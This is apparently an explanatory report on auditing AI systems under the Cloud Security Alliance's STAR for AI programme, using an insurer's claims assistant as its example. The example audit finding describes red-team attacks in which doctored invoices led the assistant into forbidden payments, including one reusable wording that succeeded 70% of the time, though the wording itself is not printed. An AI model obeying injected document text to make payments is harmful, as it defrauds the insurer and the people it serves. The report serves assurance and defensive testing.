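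Companies could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps, a plan to close them and a target date. This is a sensible way to encourage honest answers, but it lets the company decide which gaps are minor. The insurer might consider the accident descriptions a minor gap because only one of several routes was affected, even though an attacker needs only one route.

On 5 March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published rules for outside auditors who assess against the AICM. *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) is for certification bodies that assess against the AICM as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit. *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) is for accountants, and its topics include competence, ethics and the scope of a SOC 2+ examination.

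In November 2026 the Alliance announced Level 2 again, this time with the three certification routes and the SOC 2 route (Catugal, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*). Level 2 has the same name as a year earlier, but someone outside the company now has to assess the AICM controls. This is a large improvement, and it makes the date and route of a listing important.

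Some sources still use the old definition of Level 2. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), published in May, two months after the new rules, describes it as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate plus automated scoring. Company announcements can also be ambiguous. Theta Lake's *Adds STAR for AI Level II Security Certification* (2026), from the same month, attributes the company's new certification to the AICM combined with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which fits either definition. An insurer buying from such a supplier should ask who tested the AICM controls and ask to see the result.

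### How many companies have taken part

Security Boulevard reports that the registry holds more than 3,400 assessments. That total includes the much older programme for cloud services, and one company can have several assessments, so it does not measure how many organisations have had an AI system assessed.

Few companies reached Level 2 at first. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two, in November 2025. Andesite, which sells AI for security operations, announced in January 2026 that it was the third. Theta Lake had joined them by May. According to Security Boulevard, the early participants were large cloud and software companies with existing compliance departments, and companies selling security products for AI agents were missing. If the insurer replaced its own input filter with a commercial one, it might therefore find no listing for the vendor.

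Some entries in the registry are not STAR for AI levels. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) displays an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a "partner entry", the registry's category for assurance issued by another body. Since mid-2026, a listing can also display AIUC-1 certification for AI agents. According to Lagonsin's *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (2026), that standard requires quarterly attack tests and a yearly review of controls.

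Quarterly tests suit AI better than an annual visit, but four tests would still cover at most four of the 14 filter versions that the insurer released in a year. ISO certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. At the same rate of release, the insurer would use about 42 versions of the filter over that period.

### A finding for the claims assistant

An auditor can make the result much more useful by stating what it applies to. The example finding below uses invented results and the test plan that the insurer agreed to in advance.

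> From 1 to 10 September 2026, we attacked a copy of the claims assistant to find out whether an outsider's text could cause a payment that the insurer's rules forbid (AICM version 1.1, AIS-15). The copy used version 10 of the filter, version 6 of the standing prompt and the rented model named in the appendix, which also gives the filter's hash. Attack software made 1,000 attempts, each with a different wording, and obtained three payments (0.3%). If the attempts were independent, we are 95% confident that attacks of this kind succeed no more than 0.8% of the time, which is within the insurer's limit of 1%. Three specialists each had 40 hours, up to 500 submissions and the filter's weights. One obtained a payment after 22 hours, and the same wording then worked on 14 of 20 other claims. The other two obtained no payments. We report the reusable attack as a serious weakness, which the insurer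 has not yet corrected. With the same settings, the filter blocked 12 of 2,000 ordinary documents (0.6%), against a limit of 1%. The payment tool refused every request above £500. We could not examine how the developer trained the rented model. This result applies only to the versions named, and expires when any of them changes or on 10 March 2027, whichever comes first.

The two attack results should be reported together, because a reader who saw only the 0.3% would think the assistant very hard to cheat. Once written, the specialist's wording worked 70% of the time. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate is probably between 46% and 88%.

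The finding also lets the insurer estimate its loss. At £125 an hour, the specialist's 22 hours cost £2,750, so a fraudster would need six payments of £500 to make a profit. At a 70% success rate, that takes about nine claims. In the monitoring test, staff stopped 16 of 20 payments caused by doctored invoices within 24 hours. If they did equally well here, the fraudster would keep a payment from only 14% of claims and would need about 43 claims to collect six payments, and staff would probably have noticed the pattern long before then.

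That estimate holds only if staff miss fraudulent payments at random. If the monitoring rules never flag this style of invoice, the fraudster keeps every payment. The auditor should therefore plant the successful attack as a test event and check that monitoring flags it before treating monitoring as a compensating control.

Filter releases are 26 days apart on average, so under the expiry terms the result would probably lapse within a month. That will look severe to anyone used to annual reports. The insurer can keep its assurance current by running the agreed tests before each release and publishing a dated addendum, which should state that the insurer ran the tests, not the auditor.

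### What a pass or a maturity score leaves out

One auditor could reduce all this to "AIS-15: met" because 0.8% is below 1%, while another might write "not met" because of the reusable attack. From either verdict alone, the customer couldn't tell which result the auditor had relied on, which version of the filter it applied to, or whether anyone had attacked the assistant.

The accountant's overall opinion in a SOC 2 report can hide similar detail. It may be unqualified (no significant reservations), qualified (satisfactory except for a stated problem) or adverse. The accountant can give an unqualified opinion even when the table of results shows a failed test, if they decide that other controls make up for it. The customer should read the table as well as the opinion.

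A maturity score rates how well developed an organisation's processes are, often from 1 for improvised work to 5 for work that the organisation measures and continually improves. The insurer might receive these scores:

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy on hostile input | 5 |
| Staff training | 5 |
| Logging | 4 |
| Resistance to doctored documents | 2 |

The average of 4 lets staff training offset a filter that a specialist can get past. Such averages also have no fixed meaning, because the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily equal to the step from 4 to 5. The insurer could also raise its score by writing better procedures without improving the filter.

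Maturity scores are useful for planning. A manager could use them to see which department has no incident procedure, or whether the company has improved since last year. But they are a poor substitute for test results, and so is the Valid-AI-ted score, since the Alliance introduced Valid-AI-ted as a maturity assessment tool.

The insurer could publish the finding alongside its registry listing, without the wording of the successful attack. Few companies will voluntarily disclose a serious weakness, so customers with bargaining power should ask for such findings in their contracts.

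### Whether the auditor is competent

An auditor of the claims assistant needs to check a population, read code that builds prompts, and judge whether a set of attacks was any good. Few people can do all three. An accounting firm can hire specialists for the attacks, but someone on the audit team must know enough to notice if they tested only crude commands.

An accreditation body assesses the certification body, which assesses the company seeking certification. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, applies to bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and aims to support the certification bodies' competence, consistency and reliability.

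*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), shows how an accreditation body applies these requirements. The certification body fills in a checklist to show how its documents meet each requirement, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. A document review can establish that a certification body has rules for choosing qualified auditors, but the accreditation body also has to watch those auditors on an actual audit to learn whether they do good work.

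ISO/IEC 42006 concerns audits of management systems, so compliance with it is weak evidence that an auditor can test a filter. The Alliance's March 2026 rules partly address this by adding requirements for assessing the AICM. A customer can still ask whether the auditors on a particular audit had attacked a language model before.

Credentials for individuals are another source of evidence. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) to people who already hold an audit qualification. The Cloud Security Alliance offers the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential, one of two programmes for which it won a silver award in 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). AAIA is closer to the auditor's job because it builds on existing audit training, but neither credential would replace a record of finding real weaknesses.

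The insurer could test candidates directly by giving each one a copy of the assistant with three known faults: accident descriptions placed among the instructions, a cache missing from the inventory, and a payment rule that is applied to one policy at a time. Finding all three in two days would be better evidence of relevant skill than most certificates. The insurer should use faults it has already corrected on the live system and keep the exercise separate from the audit.

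### Whether the auditor is independent

The insurer chooses and pays its auditor, as cloud providers do. The auditor may lose next year's work by reporting a serious weakness, and probably won't face consequences for overlooking one unless a fraud becomes public. Professional rules are meant to offset this incentive, but they don't apply to everyone who sells assurance. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that some sellers are technology consultancies or internal audit teams, which may not follow the standards that bind CPAs.

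A consultancy may well be better at attacking the filter, but the person who signs an assurance report has different duties. In an assurance engagement, as Accounting Today describes it, the practitioner designs procedures based on risk, gathers enough appropriate evidence and expresses a conclusion. A consultant contracted to "run 300 attacks" could run them and have no duty to ask whether the insurer had left a filter version off the list. The insurer could use the consultancy for the attacks and an independent auditor for the conclusion.

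It is hard for an audit firm to both help a company and judge it. If the firm drafts the company's answers to the insurer's questionnaire, it will later have to decide whether its own answers were accurate. The same problem arises if the firm designs the filter's training or picks the attack limit. The insurer should ask every bidder what other work it has done for the company and how much of its income comes from compliance-software vendors that send it clients.

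The Alliance writes the matrix, sells the automated scoring and runs the registry. It also collects certification and attestation fees to fund the STAR programme, so more listings bring it more income. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Code of Practice for Assessment Firms Offering STAR* includes sales pitch templates for audit firms and advice on how to "effectively upsell STAR services to clients". Selling a service is legitimate, and the programme needs participants to be useful. But the Alliance has conflicting incentives, because strict rules make the badge credible while easy ones attract more companies.

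Publishing how many applicants fail would help outsiders judge what the badge is worth. If 98% of companies passed Valid-AI-ted within ten attempts, the badge would distinguish very few applicants from the rest. A pass rate of 60% would be more informative, though it wouldn't by itself prove that the software was failing the right companies.

### Delve and LiteLLM

Two separate events in March 2026 brought these worries to public attention. The first concerned Delve, a start-up that sells compliance-automation software. Such software collects evidence from a company's systems, supplies draft policies and passes the material to an auditor. An anonymous online post accused Delve of misleading customers about whether they complied with security and privacy standards. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final reports.

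The other event was an attack on LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program call many language models through one interface. Attackers published versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications, so press coverage linked the two events.

We can't conclude from the malware that the allegations against Delve were true, or from the allegations how the malware got in. A company with a thorough auditor can suffer the same attack. Its certificate would mean that it had a working management system, or that a sample of its controls had operated over some past period. Neither would stop an attacker who gains the ability to publish a release.

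If the insurer had called its rented model through LiteLLM, the malware could have stolen its API key. Two controls might have limited the harm to LiteLLM's users. Installing only versions with an approved hash would have prevented the malicious release from being installed automatically. An engineer could still have approved that release in the hours before anyone discovered the malware, so waiting several days before routine updates would also help. The auditor can test both controls by making a newer, unapproved package available to a test server and checking that the server does not install it.

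Delve's defence also shows that, for any automated audit, a customer needs to establish whether the auditor issued the report independently. If so, the auditor should be able to name the tests they designed, the populations they checked and the evidence they rejected.

### How accountants police SOC 2 work

The AICPA has warned its members about "quick-turn" engagements, and a Journal of Accountancy article with that phrase in its title covers the risks. A quick audit can be harmless if the records are in good order and software has already gathered them. But a Type 2 report covers a period of time, so an auditor can't honestly report in June that a company's controls worked for half a year if the first ones were installed in May.

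The AICPA oversees this work partly through peer review. About every three years, another accounting firm examines a sample of the reviewed firm's engagements, which must include SOC work if the reviewed firm does any. The reviewer looks at the working papers, so they should notice a report with no testing behind it.

Peer reviews are infrequent compared with how fast firms can issue reports. A firm that started issuing careless reports just after one review could continue for nearly three years before the next. At 200 reports a year, it would issue almost 600 in that time, and the reviewer might read a handful of them. More frequent reviews of firms whose SOC business is growing unusually fast would shorten the delay.

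AI controls make the reviewer's job harder too. A reviewer who knows SOC 2 well but has never tested a language model could confirm that the working papers contain an attack report without noticing that all 300 attacks used the same wording. The review team for SOC 2+ examinations against the AICM needs someone who can judge the attacks. A customer can ask the firm for its latest peer review report and find out whether the reviewer looked at any AI work.

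### New demands for audits

Until recently, companies had their AI systems audited mainly because customers asked. Governments are now adding their own demands on the companies that build the most capable models.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law resembles California's SB 53, which makes developers publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks. An audit under such a law would naturally check whether the developer follows its framework.

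An AICM audit would answer only part of that question. A developer's framework might promise to protect model weights from theft, to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the model exceeds a stated threshold. The matrix's objectives on access, encryption and model files apply to the promise about theft. To check the other two promises, the auditor would have to examine the tests, judge whether they could have detected a model's ability to help with such weapons, and find out who decided on the release. The criteria for that work are in the developer's framework, and a STAR for AI certificate would not show that anyone had applied them.

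The other demand comes from the White House. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September, so missing one would not break any law.

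The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to study the company and arrange access, but can't yet know what standards the company must meet. A control matrix fits this demand better than it fits the Illinois one, because this demand concerns internal controls, which the matrix lists. An AICM audit would probably be enough if the standards require only documented controls and a responsible manager. If they set a minimum resistance to attack, the AICM would cover the topic but provide no threshold for passing.

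The Alliance is planning an annex on catastrophic risk, which it hopes will come closer to covering the frontier developers' risks. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes its subject as the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks" of advanced AI. Security Boulevard reports that the annex will cover limits on autonomy, control of tools and containment, and will include tests of whether those controls hold under attack. The last phase, from July to December 2027, is meant to produce public registry entries and a report on the state of such controls, according to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026).

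If the Alliance keeps to that schedule, the first entries will appear just before the Illinois audits begin. According to Virtualization Review, the annex will align with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The Alliance announced the plan in April, before Illinois enacted its law, so a developer would need to compare the annex with SB 315 and its own framework before relying on it for both.

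Neither demand applies to the insurer, which builds no frontier models. The insurer could still benefit if one applies to the developer of the model it rents, because an outside auditor would then see training records that the insurer's auditor cannot. The insurer should ask the developer now for the right to read the outside auditor's report, or at least the parts on prompt injection and the protection of training data, where its own audit has gaps.
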